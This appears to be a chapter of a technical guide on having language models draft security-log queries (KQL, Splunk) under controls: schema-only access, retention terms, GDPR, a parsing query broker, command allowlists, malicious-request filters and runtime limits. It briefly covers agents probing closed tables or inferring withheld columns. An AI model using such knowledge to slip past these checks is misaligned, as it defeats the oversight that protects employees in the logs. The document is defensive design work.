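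A model can draft a query without seeing any employee's records. To write the finance-server query, it has to know that a table called `SecurityEvent` exists, that the table has columns called `TimeGenerated`, `EventID`, `Computer` and `Account`, and that event 4698 records a new scheduled task. The table and column names are in the schema, and the meaning of event 4698 is in Microsoft's public documentation.

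Microsoft provides separate tools for schemas and data. `search_tables` returns schema definitions, and `query_lake` returns raw rows. But Microsoft ships them in the same collection, so a team that connects the collection for drafting queries also gets access to raw rows. In Log Analytics, an administrator can grant a permission that lets an account see metadata and run queries without reading any table's data. That would suit an account that a model uses for drafting.

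Names carry some risk because they show which security products a company runs, and a custom table named after an unannounced acquisition could reveal the deal. An organisation can give such tables neutral names before it opens the catalogue.

A model that never sees rows misses some useful information. It cannot find out that the payroll database is called HQ-SQL-04, that one system writes accounts as email addresses and another as short names, or that a column has been empty since a software update. It also cannot use the results of one query to write the next. In the Sentinel run from the previous section, the agent could in principle have repaired its failed query from the error message alone, but it needed account names from the results to write its last query, which looked up details about particular accounts.

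People can supply much of this information without giving the model access to the logs. The infrastructure team can provide the names of the finance servers. Invented sample rows can show the formats, and De La Cruz and colleagues propose synthetic tables for testing. For a follow-up, the analyst reads the results and types in the one account worth pursuing, so the model receives one name instead of a hundred rows. This is slower and rules out an agent that investigates alone.

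Elastic chose the other course for its own security team. Fixed queries first close alerts that have a known innocent explanation, without a model. For the rest, a workflow gathers context from more than 20 sources, including the user's role, location and recent sign-ins, and puts it in a model's prompt. Elastic reports that an investigation that takes 30 minutes manually now takes under three. Nobody outside the company has checked this figure for its own product, but it helps explain why teams want to share rows. Deciding whether an alert is genuine requires the evidence. Elastic sends the prompts only to providers that document zero data retention, and suggests running a model on the customer's own machines for highly sensitive environments.

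### What model providers keep

"Zero data retention" is a contract term with exceptions that matter for security logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and responses sent through its API. It does not train on that data unless the customer opts in. Customers can apply to exclude their content from these logs, but some features also store data separately to work. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them, even for customers with zero data retention. Anything a model sends to an outside MCP server is subject to that server's retention policy.

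Anthropic's ordinary terms are similar. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days but keeps content that its classifiers flag as a policy violation for up to two years. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the two-year exception also applies to customers with zero retention. This matters to a SOC because its prompts may be full of malware commands and phishing text, which is roughly what a misuse classifier is designed to detect. It is unclear how often Anthropic flags legitimate security work.

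Even with the same model and contract, the data Anthropic retains may also depend on how a team connects its tools. Anthropic's zero-retention arrangement covers ordinary messages but excludes the MCP connector, which lets Anthropic's service call a customer's MCP server directly. If the customer's own software fetches the rows and sends them as a message, the arrangement covers them.

Switching an agent to a newer model can also create a store of log data that the engineer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, in a version from November 2026, sets a minimum retention of 30 days for the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable with zero retention for internal work while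 the company introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account.

If Microsoft's systems flag a possible violation on Azure, its cloud, the company may capture a sample of prompts and responses for human review. It keeps the sample within the customer's region. If Microsoft has approved a customer's request to turn off this monitoring, it stores nothing for that customer.

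Because the terms depend on many details, the allowlist should record the provider, model and connection method it was written for, and the date someone last read the terms.

### Logs about employees under the GDPR

Most of the tables in the example record what named employees did at work, so in the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to searching them. Two principles in its Article 5 are relevant to the allowlist. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes.

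Under recital 49 of the GDPR, an organisation has a legitimate interest in processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate for network and information security. Checking on staff is a different purpose. Suppose a manager asks the tool which people in the finance team most often sign in after ten in the morning. The query would pass every technical check, because it would read an allowed table, cover 30 days and return a short list, but its purpose would be wrong. This is why each request should carry a case number and a reason, and why the allowlist records what each table is for.

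Minimisation applies to columns, rows and dates. An investigation of the finance servers doesn't need events from every server, and rarely needs a year of them. Minimisation also applies to what the model receives. If column names are enough to draft the query, sending sample rows about real employees is hard to justify. Masking helps, but it does not exempt the data from the GDPR, since recital 26 treats pseudonymised data as personal when someone could use additional information to identify the person.

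An outside model provider that handles the rows on the organisation's behalf is normally a processor, and Article 28 requires a contract with it. Which company is the processor depends on how the organisation accesses the model. For Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic says the cloud provider is the processor. Article 35 also requires an impact assessment where processing is likely to create a high risk for people, and systematic monitoring of employees is a common reason for one.

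Whether staff representatives have a say depends largely on national law. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the Federal Labour Court applies this rule even to technology that is merely capable of such monitoring. French employers must inform and consult the staff committee before they introduce a means of monitoring employees' activity. A company may already have an agreement covering its SIEM, but if it was written for a few trained analysts using KQL, it may not cover a tool that answers anyone's question in plain German. It's better to ask before the pilot.

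### When the evidence lies outside the list

Experienced threat hunters have a serious objection to limiting the model to a list of logs. Intruders choose their own route, and a list based on last year's incidents will favour the logs that mattered then. If an attacker got in through the backup software and its logs weren't on the list, an agent could search six permitted tables thoroughly and report nothing unusual.

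Opening every table would meet the objection at the cost of giving up the controls. A better reply is to extend access for one case and for a limited time. For the suspicious forwarding rule in the earlier example, the request might read:

```
case:     INC-2047
table:    EmailEvents
columns:  Timestamp, SenderFromAddress, RecipientEmailAddress
period:   1-14 October
reason:   forwarding rule found on a finance mailbox
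expires:  16 October, 18:00
```

Once an authorised person other than the analyst approves the request, the broker adds the table to that case's scope. The broker should check the expiry time whenever a query runs, because an agent session can stay open overnight. Sentinel's row scopes are poorly suited to this kind of temporary access because a new tagging rule can take up to an hour to take effect and doesn't apply to the older rows that an investigator wants. Rows that the agent has already read may remain in a chat history, an incident or a provider's logs well after access expires.

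The extension only partly addresses the hunters' concern, because people request a table only if they already suspect it matters. It helps to let the model read the descriptions of all the tables but the rows of only a few. The model can then suggest that the backup logs might explain a gap, and the analyst can request access to them. Hunters also keep their own access, so they can still look elsewhere even if the agent's list is narrow.

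Extensions are harder to get for an agent working overnight, because nobody may be awake to approve them. The organisation can pay for an on-call approver, accept the wait, or give overnight agents standing access to a few extra tables. Past extensions are a good guide to which tables to add. If analysts requested the backup logs in eight of the last ten cases, the owner should probably add them at the next review. The owner can also remove any table that no agent has queried since the previous review.

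## Getting a draft query that matches the data and the question

An allowlist limits which tables a draft query may use, but it doesn't make the draft correct. A model that has never seen an organisation's tables will often guess their names. Much of a drafting system's work is therefore finding the right information to put in the prompt.

### From question to draft

In *NL2KQL*, Tang, Abdi and colleagues (2024) described what they believe was the first complete system for turning plain English into KQL. The system relies on a catalogue of each table's name, description and columns, including the possible values of any column that has only a few. A language model writes a longer summary of each table, and an embedding model converts it into a list of numbers so that software can measure how close the summary is in meaning to another text.

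For the question about scheduled tasks on the finance servers, the system would work like this:

1. **Retrieve the schema.** The software drops every table the user may not read, compares the question with the remaining summaries, and keeps up to nine of the closest tables with all their columns. `SecurityEvent` should be among them.
2. **Add examples.** It picks two sample questions that resemble this one, with their queries, from a small library that a language model wrote for the same database.
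3. **Generate.** The model receives the question, the schema, the examples and a short guide to KQL, and writes a draft.
4. **Test.** Microsoft's KQL parser checks the draft against the schema without running it.
5. **Repair.** Fixed rules correct common errors, such as a missing operator. If the draft names a column that does not exist, the software looks for one with a very similar description and substitutes it.

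Tang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They ran each draft and a security analyst's query for the same question, then scored the overlap between the returned rows from 0 to 1. GPT-4 with only the question scored 0.08. Adding a guide to KQL raised the score to 0.17, and adding the examples raised it to 0.33. The full system scored 0.53. Its score fell to 0.48 when the model received the whole schema instead of the retrieved part, so choosing the right tables worked better than including them all.

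Repair made little difference to the rows returned. Without it, the share of drafts that were valid against the schema fell from 96% to 94%, and the row overlap fell by less than 0.01. Repair can also hide errors. For example, if a draft uses a column called `CreatorAccount`, which does not exist, and the software substitutes `TargetAccount`, which does, the query no longer produces an error message but may show the wrong person. An analyst should see any substitution before relying on the result.

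Later systems change parts of this sequence. Palo Alto Networks' *NL2XQL* (2025) describes a system for the company's own query language. A model first outlines the query and then implements each step, but the company gives no accuracy figures. Muzammil and colleagues replace the repair rules with a larger model that corrects a small model's draft. When the larger model had the schema, 91% of the final queries used tables and columns correctly. Without it, only 54% did, which suggests that asking a second model to check a query is of little use unless that model has the schema.

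### Free-form drafts and approved templates

In the system above, the model writes the whole query. Suppose the infrastructure team has supplied the names of the two finance servers, so the model no longer has to guess that they start with "FIN-". It might produce:

```
SecurityEvent
| where TimeGenerated > ago(7d)
| where EventID == 4698
| where Computer in ("FIN-FS-02", "HQ-SQL-04")
| project TimeGenerated, Account, Computer
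```

With an approved template, a person has already written the query and left blanks for the model:

```
let Servers = _GetWatchlist("ServerGroups")
    | where GroupName == "{server_group}"
    | project ComputerName;
SecurityEvent
| where TimeGenerated > ago({days}d)
| where EventID == 4698
| where Computer in~ (Servers)
| project TimeGenerated, Account, Computer
```

The first three lines look up the servers in a reference list that the infrastructure team keeps in Sentinel. The model chooses this template and returns two values, `finance` and `7`. Before inserting them, the software checks that the group exists and that the number of days is a whole number from 1 to 30. It should never insert an unchecked value, because a stray quotation mark could change what the query does.

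The template's author has to get the table, event number and server names right only once, and can test them against real logs before anybody relies on them. Any of them can be wrong in each new free-form draft. With the template, the model can still pick the wrong query or the wrong group, and the reference list can go out of date. If nobody adds a new finance server to the list, every search that uses the list will miss it.

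There is little evidence on how much templates improve accuracy. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) uses templates to guide a model that writes rules in Sigma, a format that converts into several vendors' query languages. But its relevance score measures how closely the wording of the rules matches the threat report they are based on, so a rule could score well and still miss the attack. De La Cruz and colleagues propose comparing free-form queries with template queries, which would be more useful.

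Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to try the templates first and allow a free-form draft only when no template fits and someone who reads KQL can review the draft. When analysts keep asking the same free-form question, a template owner can turn the reviewed query into a new template.

### Four levels of correctness

People often say that a model "gets the query right" without saying what they checked. There are four levels:

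1. **It parses.** The brackets match, and the operators are in the right places.
2. **Its tables and columns exist.** Every name in the query is in the schema, and the types fit.
3. **It returns the right records.** The results include the events that the question describes and leave out the rest.
4. **It answers what the analyst meant.** The question, as the query expresses it, is the one the analyst needed to ask.

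Software can check the first two without running the query. The next two depend on what the logs contain and what the analyst is trying to find out.

The free-form draft above parses, uses a table and columns that exist, and names the right servers. But in the invented company's logs, the `Computer` column holds full network names, such as `FIN-FS-02.corp.example`, and the `in` operator requires an exact match. The query therefore returns nothing, however many tasks an intruder has created. The parser checks that `Computer` is a text column, but it does not check which values the column contains. The original guess, `startswith "FIN-"`, would at least have found one of the two servers.

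This version compares only the part of the name before the first dot, and ignores upper and lower case:

```
| where tostring(split(Computer, ".")[0]) in~ ("FIN-FS-02", "HQ-SQL-04")
```

The corrected query returns every newly created task on both servers, but it may still not answer the question the analyst meant to ask. If the analyst is worried that an intruder is using a scheduled task to stay on the server, changes to existing tasks matter too, and event 4698 does not cover those. The query leaves them out because the question said "created".

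Small errors in a query's values are easy to overlook. *Chain-of-Thought Augmented Fine‑Tuning of a Distilled Llama‑8B Model* (Radah, Chaoui and Saadi, 2025) includes an example query for detecting PsExec, a tool for running programs on another Windows computer. The paper's text correctly gives the name of the service that PsExec installs as PSEXESVC, but the query searches for PSEXECSVC, with an extra C, and so would miss it. This may be only a typing error in the article. The step-by-step explanation printed with the query uses the correct name twice before repeating the misspelling, so a reader who checked only the explanation would probably approve the query.

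### What the accuracy studies measured

Muzammil and colleagues report that drafts from their pair of models scored 0.987 for syntax and 0.906 for "semantic" accuracy on 230 questions about Microsoft Defender data. On 83 questions from a public collection called Sentinel-Queries, the drafts scored 0.964 and 0.831.

The 0.906 "semantic" score is the share of queries whose tables and columns are valid for the schema, not the share that gave the right answer. The newest version of the study calls the measure "schema-valid" instead. The finance-server draft would pass even though it returns nothing. The name of the second collection is also misleading, because the 83 questions come from its Defender sections and use the same schema. They test whether the system can handle new questions, but not unfamiliar tables.

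The other scores are lower. The table below compares them with the scores Tang and colleagues reported for the original system, which they tested on the same 230 Defender questions and another 197 for Sentinel.

| What the score measures | NL2KQL (2024) | Small-model pair, Defender | Small-model pair, Sentinel-Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query parses | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.964 |
| Tables and columns are valid | 0.960 | 0.906 | 0.831 |
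| Tables match the reference query | 0.822 | 0.659 | 0.429 |
| Filter columns match | 0.699 | 0.537 | 0.267 |
| Filter values match | 0.666 | 0.562 | 0.100 |
| Returned rows match | 0.534 | Not scored | Not scored |

The scores for tables, filter columns and filter values compare each draft with a single reference query. They probably understate how many drafts would work, because differently written queries can return identical results, as Tang and colleagues and Palo Alto Networks both point out. Comparing the rows that the queries return avoids much of this problem. The row score divides the number of rows that both queries return by the number that either returns. If each query returned ten rows and seven were the same, the score would be 7/13, or about 0.54, close to the average for NL2KQL. A similar average could also come from a tool that produced perfect drafts half the time and useless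 ones the other half, and that tool would be much harder to rely on.

All of these results come from older models. In May 2026, *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* reported tests of two models then close to the frontier. Its system, Sieve, has a model write a short program, usually in Python, to search raw log files, so the results do not transfer directly to KQL. The test had 133 questions whose answers the researchers had worked out in advance. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of returned rows that are correct with the share of correct rows that are returned.

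*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* reports scores of 0.947 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.838 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On questions that required counting or linking several events, they scored 0.925 and 0.764. The researchers developed the prompt with Gemini, which may account for some of the gap. Every GPT-5.4 program that scored zero ran without an error but returned the wrong rows, so a system that retries only after an error message would have caught none of them.

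The generated programs often failed because they missed one of the ways a log records the same event. One question asked for failed sign-ins to the administrator account, `root`. Given only one sample line from the log, the model wrote a program that looked for "Failed password for root". The log also recorded these failures in another format, with the account name in a separate field, so the program scored zero. When the model was given an example of each message format, it wrote code for both.

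People also write queries that miss relevant message types. The researchers wrote their own scripts for all 133 questions, imitating an analyst with only a few minutes. One script found only 42,000 of 152,000 matching lines because it covered only two of the message types that contained the information. On the harder questions, the average error (1 minus F1) was 0.34 for the handwritten scripts and 0.10 for Sieve with Gemini. The researchers wrote both the scripts and the answers, so another team might get a different gap, but a hurried handwritten query is clearly not a safe standard for judging a model.

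The most relevant recent test for KQL comes from Microsoft. In *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran attacks on real systems in an isolated environment and collected the logs. They then gave agents reports about such attacks and asked them to write detection queries. One task was to find scheduled jobs created with the Linux command `at`. The agents could inspect the tables and test queries before submitting an answer.

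Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 16 model configurations, with 0.637 out of 1. Steps along the way, such as finding the right report, made up 35% of the marks and the finished work made up 65%, so the score is not the percentage of queries that were correct. For the finished work, Opus earned 0.372 of the available 0.65, or about 57%, and part of that came from another model's judgment of a Sigma rule.

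All configurations scored similarly on choosing log sources, from 0.78 to 0.88, but their scores for the finished work varied far more, from 0.179 to 0.372. The models seem to differ in how well they write the query conditions after finding the right table. Newer models will probably do better on both tests, but their scores would need the same careful reading. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026), for example, uses a judge model to rate how selective a generated rule is, instead of counting what the rule matches in labelled logs.

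Questions that span several logs raise a different difficulty. In *Comparing Language Models of Different Scales for Security-Focused Tabular Query Generation*, Poladi and Dandapat (2025) tested 13 models on scenarios with up to three linked tables, such as sign-ins, audit records and cloud activity. The "queries" were questions in English, which the models wrote and answered from the tables. Two people graded the results. The study therefore did not test the models on KQL.

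GPT-4.1 had the highest answer accuracy, at 82%, and the weakest models scored 44%. Reasoning was usually more accurate than the answers. DeepSeek V3's reasoning was correct 96% of the time and its answers 74%, while one small model's figures were 84% and 44%, so an analyst should check the result even when the explanation is sound.

For most of the models, adding the tables' contents to the schemas helped only marginally, which is some support for letting a model draft from column names alone. But a KQL filter has to match the stored text exactly, as the finance-server draft showed, and a schema entry like "Computer: text" doesn't give the format of that text. The catalogue's maintainers can add the format to the column's description ("full network name, for example SRV-01.corp.example") without giving the model any real rows.

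An organisation cannot learn from these studies how often a current model's KQL will return the right records from its own tables. To find out, it needs a set of its own questions with known answers. A later section covers how accurate the drafts should be before more people may use them.

### When a wrong query returns nothing

An analyst can see that a query needs fixing when it produces a syntax error message or is so broad that it returns thousands of rows. But Muzammil and colleagues note that a query filtering on the wrong column returns no rows and gives no warning, so a real threat can go undetected.

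An empty result from a faulty query is easy to believe because a correct query also returns nothing when nothing has happened. The analyst asked whether anyone had created a task on the finance servers, and the empty result looks like a no. A model's summary may then state as fact that no one did.

In a hypothetical investigation of 100 servers, an intruder has created a task on 20 of them, and there are no routine tasks. If half of the draft queries would miss a task that is there, the searches find 10 of the intruder's tasks and miss 10. The searches of the other 80 servers correctly return nothing, so 90 searches come back empty, and 10 of those, or one in nine, are for servers that have an intruder's task. If checking the drafts reduces the misses from half to one in twenty, only one of 81 empty results is wrong.

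In both cases, an empty result still lowers the chance of a task below one in five. How far it should fall depends on how likely the query was to find a task if there was one, and analysts rarely have a figure for that when they close a case.

### Checks before trusting an empty result

The best check is to run the query on an event that is known to have happened. If the maintenance team created a task on FIN-FS-02 on 2 October, the analyst can change only the query's dates to include that day, and the task should appear in the results. If there is no suitable event, an administrator can create a harmless task on the server, wait for the log to arrive, and delete the task afterwards. This check does not require reading KQL, so it is especially useful for the novices these tools are meant to help.

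Testing a query against one known event checks only the format in which that event was recorded. A search for failed sign-ins could find the "Failed password" message and still miss failures recorded in another format, so the analyst should test the query on an example of each format that the log's owner knows about.

If the known event does not appear, counting the rows that remain after each filter usually shows why. For the faulty finance-server draft, the counts might be:

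```
events in SecurityEvent, last 7 days          41,200,000
... that record a new scheduled task                 312
... on "FIN-FS-02" or "HQ-SQL-04"                      0
```

The 312 events show that at least some computers are recording new tasks. The zero could be the true answer, and the analyst can check by counting events of any type from the two servers. A running Windows server normally produces security events all day. If that count is also zero, either the names are wrong or the logs are not arriving. If the servers have other events but none for new tasks, they may not be auditing task creation. These queries return only totals, so the analyst can run them without opening anybody's records, although the queries still use processing capacity.

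Restating the query in plain words also helps catch a query that works but answers the wrong question. Muzammil and colleagues unintentionally give a good example. Their question asks which devices connected *to* a certain internet address in the last week. Their query keeps only each device's most recent successful connection, then filters on `LocalIP`, the device's own address. In plain words, it finds devices that last connected *from* that address. The mismatch is easy to miss in six lines of KQL but obvious when the restatement is compared with the question.

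A model can write the restatement, as long as it is given only the query. If it is also given the question, it may repeat what the query was supposed to do. Tang and colleagues used a similar method to build their library of examples. A model wrote a query, described it in English, and wrote a second query with that description in the prompt. They discarded the pair if the two queries differed too much. Restating the query would not have caught the missing network suffix on FIN-FS-02, however, because "tasks created on FIN-FS-02" sounds right.

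For an important question, it's also worth asking for a second draft in a fresh session and comparing the rows the two queries return. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* found that a few questions got a perfect score on some runs and zero on others. If the rows differ, at least one draft is wrong, but matching rows are weaker evidence that both are right, because the same model can make the same bad guess twice.

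If none of these checks is possible, perhaps because the server is offline and nobody knows of a past event to test against, the case notes should give the query, the dates it covered and the fact that nobody confirmed it could find such an event. A note saying only "No tasks found" would lead the next analyst to rule out the finance servers.

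## Checking the draft and limiting what it can read

A query can answer the analyst's question correctly and still read a table the organisation has closed to the tool. The query broker therefore checks every draft just before it runs, and allows, rewrites, refuses or escalates it.

Some systems apply limits earlier, while the model is writing. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* does this with lists of valid syntax for each platform. This helps a draft run, but a command that emails the results to someone is also valid syntax, and an analyst can edit the text after the model has finished. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents with powerful permissions, points out that filtering a model's input does not control what the system later executes.

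### Parsing the query

Parsing turns a query's text into a tree that shows which operation applies to which data. Microsoft's engine builds such a tree whenever it runs a KQL query, and a broker can use Microsoft's parser to build one without running the query.

Suppose the analyst asks who created scheduled tasks on the finance servers, and the model adds each person's manager so that the analyst knows whom to call:

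```
SecurityEvent
| where TimeGenerated > ago(7d)
| where EventID == 4698
| where tostring(split(Computer, ".")[0]) in~ ("FIN-FS-02", "HQ-SQL-04")
| join kind=inner (IdentityInfo | project AccountName, Manager)
    on $left.SubjectUserName == $right.AccountName
| project TimeGenerated, Account, Manager
```

The tree looks roughly like this:

```
project: TimeGenerated, Account, Manager
└── join
    ├── where: last 7 days, event 4698, two servers
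    │   └── table: SecurityEvent
    └── project: AccountName, Manager
        └── table: IdentityInfo
```

The broker follows every branch of the tree, including joins and nested searches, and lists the tables at the ends. The list includes `IdentityInfo`, which is inside brackets halfway down the text but is a source like any other in the tree.

A query can read tables that its text doesn't name. The approved template in the previous section calls `_GetWatchlist` to look up the finance servers, and that function reads the table where Sentinel keeps its reference lists. The broker has to replace each function with its definition, including any functions called within that definition, until only real tables remain. The invented company would need to add the reference-list table to its allowlist, or its broker would reject the approved template.

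Wildcards make it harder to tell which tables a query will read. `union Sec*` reads every table whose name begins with "Sec", including any added later. The broker can look up and check all the matching tables each time, but refusing wildcards is simpler. If a Splunk search doesn't name an index, Splunk searches a default list of indexes for the user's role, and that list can also contain wildcards.

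A familiar name can also refer to an unexpected table. One query in the Microsoft Sentinel data lake can cover several workspaces, so `workspace("hr-archive").SecurityEvent` is a different table from the one the server team approved. If the broker cannot resolve a name, it should refuse the query.

A check that only searches the text for forbidden words is quicker to write but much weaker. It would find `EmailEvents` in a query but miss the same table behind a wildcard or a saved function. It would also refuse harmless searches: a ban on the word "script", meant to stop Splunk's `script` command, would block an analyst who wants events that mention a script, which is an everyday request in a SOC. Time filters are difficult to judge by their words too:

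```
| where TimeGenerated > ago(7d) or EventID == 4698
```

This line includes a seven-day limit, but because of the `or`, it also keeps new-task events of any age. The broker can detect this from the tree, where the date condition is only one of two alternatives.

The broker and the search engine must also parse the query the same way. Otherwise, the engine runs a different query from the one the broker approved. It's safest to use the vendor's own parser, keep its version up to date, and run the exact query that passed the check instead of accepting a new copy from the model.

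### Three drafts through the check

The whole check fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
check(draft, request):
    tree = parse(draft)
    if parsing fails:                                  REFUSE

    sources = resolve(tree)     # joins, nested searches, functions, wildcards
    if any source is unknown:                          REFUSE
    if any source is outside effective_access:         REFUSE
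    if any command is not on the command list:         REFUSE
    if the query names a withheld column:              REFUSE

    for each source:
        if it has no time filter:      add the request's period
        if its period is too long:                     REFUSE
    if the output columns are not named:  add the permitted ones

    if the request needs a person's approval:          ESCALATE
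    if the query changed:                              REWRITE, and list the changes
    otherwise:                                         ALLOW
```

The broker looks up effective access for each request. Effective access covers only what the user's rights, the tool's rights and the case scope all allow, so the same draft can pass for one case and fail for another.

**Allowed.** This is the corrected draft from the previous section:

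```
SecurityEvent
| where TimeGenerated > ago(7d)
| where EventID == 4698
| where tostring(split(Computer, ".")[0]) in~ ("FIN-FS-02", "HQ-SQL-04")
| project TimeGenerated, Account, Computer
```

It reads one permitted table for seven days, uses only ordinary commands and returns three permitted columns. The broker runs it unchanged.

**Rewritten.** Another draft omits the date and the columns:

```
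SecurityEvent
| where EventID == 4698
| where tostring(split(Computer, ".")[0]) in~ ("FIN-FS-02", "HQ-SQL-04")
```

The draft query would search the whole table and return every column, including the command lines and task contents that the server team withheld. The broker limits the search to the seven days the analyst requested and adds a `project` line with the permitted columns. The analyst sees both changes beside the result.

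The broker inserts the time filter directly after the table's name rather than at the end of the query, because a query that counts rows may discard their dates before the last line. In a join, each table needs its own filter. Otherwise, a query limited to seven days of one table can search the other table's whole history.

If a draft query's time period is too long, the pseudocode rejects the draft instead of shortening the period, because shortening it would change the question. If the draft has no time period, adding the one from the request leaves the question unchanged.

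The broker refuses the draft that includes managers because the fictional company lets agents see only the column names in `IdentityInfo`, not the rows. The broker shouldn't delete the join and run the rest, because the join keeps only accounts that appear in both tables, and deleting it could change which tasks the analyst sees. A short reply is more useful: "IdentityInfo is closed to this tool. Remove it, or request a temporary extension."

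The model will probably send another draft, which does no harm if the broker checks that one too. After two or three attempts, the broker should stop accepting drafts and record what happened, because an administrator would want to know if the model repeatedly tried to reach the same closed table.

The rule on withheld columns covers filters as well as output. An agent that cannot display command lines but can count the ones containing a given word can learn a good deal about what they say by trying one word after another. However, refusing such filters would also block legitimate searches, since hunters often search command lines for the name of an attack tool and need only the names of the computers. An organisation could save that search as a template with a fixed list of tool names and refuse the filter everywhere else.

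### Which commands may run

Splunk's *Commands that trigger SPL safeguards* lists 14 built-in commands that can pose a security risk or lose data, and adds `fit`, a machine-learning command. `collect`, `outputcsv` and `outputlookup` write data, and `delete` removes events from search. `sendemail` sends information out of the platform, `script` runs a program, and `map` runs another search for each row it receives.

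Splunk also requires specific permissions for a few of these, including `sendalert`, `dump` and custom commands. But its standard "user" and "power" roles have those permissions by default, so a new agent role that inherits from "user" has them too.

A list of safe commands is a safer basis for a broker than a list of risky ones, because any command missing from a list of risky ones can run. As Radidiya describes it, Splunk's MCP server checks every query against a list of safe commands and rejects anything else. Users can search the list, so they don't have to guess why the server rejected a query.

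The default list may still allow too much for some organisations. It includes `rest`, which reads the platform's settings and can show which apps are installed or how an administrator defined a saved object. This information is useful for maintenance, but it would also help an intruder who had taken over an analyst's session. An allowlist of indexes does not restrict `rest`, and administrators cannot change the default list, so an organisation that objects to the command will probably have to block it in its own broker.

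Since July 2026, administrators have been able to add commands. An analyst might reasonably ask for `outputlookup` to save a list of suspicious accounts, but the same command could overwrite the list of finance servers that the approved templates depend on. Each added command therefore deserves the same review as a new table.

In December 2025, Splunk (2025) disclosed that an earlier version's allowlist check was incomplete, and it fixed the fault in version 0.2.4. Anyone who relies on a vendor's check should therefore install updates promptly and rerun a few saved forbidden queries after each one to confirm that the check blocks them.

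KQL has fewer commands that affect anything outside the query, but it still needs a list of allowed operators. `externaldata` reads a file from a web address, which a table allowlist doesn't cover, and `search` without a table name searches every table it can reach. A broker could start by allowing about a dozen operators, such as `where`, `project`, `summarize` and `join`, and add others when analysts show they need them.

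### Filtering malicious requests

Besides checking the query, a system can examine the request and try to judge whether the user is trying to misuse the tool, or whether text that has reached the model is meant to cause misuse.

In *AI-Driven Cyber Threat Hunting Assistant* (2025), Gavharov, Creutzburg and colleagues tested both kinds of check on queries for Elasticsearch, the search engine behind Elastic's security products. A model writes each query in a fixed structure, and software checks its fields, data types, time window and computing load. Another layer tries to detect malicious requests.

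The test used 12 hunting scenarios on several sets of logs. On the first attempt, 78% of drafts passed validation. Sending the errors back to the model for up to two retries raised that to 95%, and the system declined to answer in 3% of cases. After a schema change, a single retry fixed 88% of unknown-field errors. Telling a model why its draft failed looks promising, though 12 scenarios cover only a small part of what a SOC asks.

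The system also scored 0.91 on macro-F1, an averaged form of the F1 measure from the previous section, while a model given the schema and a few examples scored 0.84. Both had the same guardrails, so the difference comes from how the system drafts its queries and doesn't show how much the guardrails helped.

The filter blocked 97.2% of malicious requests and wrongly blocked 3.1% of legitimate ones. Those rates sound good, but most requests in a real SOC are legitimate. Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 requests, of which 20 are malicious:

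| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 20 malicious requests | about 19 | about 1 |
| 9,980 legitimate requests | about 309 | about 9,671 |

Only about one in 17 of the 328 blocked requests would be malicious, and reviewing all of them at five minutes each would take about 27 hours. It makes more sense to respond to a block by asking for a case number and a clearer reason than to treat it as evidence of wrongdoing.

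The 97.2% figure is more trustworthy if it comes from a large number of malicious requests. If the filter blocked 35 out of 36, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 85%, while 972 out of 1,000 would leave much less doubt. A model may also judge the same request differently on different days. For this reason, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* had three models judge 150 cases five times each, and argues that any test of such a control must report how much the results vary between runs.

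The parsing check doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's intentions. The same query, request and allowlist always give the same decision. But it will let a member of staff look up a former partner's sign-ins if the table is allowed and the request cites a real case. A request filter might catch that if the wording reveals the purpose. Otherwise, a person has to notice it.

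### Limits while the query runs

A query that passes every check can still return too much, run too long or crowd out other searches. Bounded execution means running it under fixed limits. Microsoft and Splunk both set some of their own:

| Limit | Sentinel data lake | Splunk MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Time range | Up to 12 years, depending on retention | Set for each role |
| Result size | 500,000 rows or 64 MB | 1,000 events |
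| Duration | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Queries at once | 10 for the whole organisation | Set for each role |
| Queries per minute | 30 for the whole organisation | No limit until an administrator sets one |

The Sentinel figures come from Microsoft's list of service limits, and Splunk's size and duration limits come from its *MCP Server tools*. Microsoft also limits streaming through its MCP server to 120 seconds and gives the data lake tools an 800-character query window. A broker that adds filters to a long draft should check that the query still fits in that window.

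Most of these limits are too loose to protect the people in the logs. The invented company might begin with 30 days, 1,000 rows, one minute and two queries at a time for each user, then adjust those numbers after seeing which legitimate searches fail.

According to Microsoft, a KQL query can remove the cap on rows with the line `set notruncation`, so a draft can easily undo that limit by accident. The broker can refuse the line, but a neater solution is to send its own row maximum with every query. The engine ignores `notruncation` whenever there is a maximum, and it uses the lowest when there is more than one, so nothing in the draft can raise the broker's limit.

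Time ranges need the most attention in Splunk. Administrators can cap them with the role setting `srchTimeWin`, which is in seconds, so 30 days is 2,592,000. Older Splunk documentation says there is no cap by default. On Splunk's forum, a user named the_wolverine reported that a new role did not inherit two other search limits from the role it was based on, and replies disagreed about whether it should. A quick way to check that the time cap applies is to sign in with the new role and run a search that the cap should stop.

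Duration limits may depend on how a query runs. In the Sentinel data lake, an ordinary query can run for four minutes, but an asynchronous (background) query can run for an hour. Splunk's MCP tool can also run a search in the background when the caller assigns it to a workload pool, a reserved share of computing power. That protects other searches, but a team should check whether the one-minute limit still applies and whether a search stops on the server when the tool times out.

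Microsoft has no per-user limit on data lake queries. When an agent runs ten at once, the service rejects everyone else's queries instead of queuing them. The broker prevents this by limiting each user to two queries at a time, though five users running two each would still reach ten.

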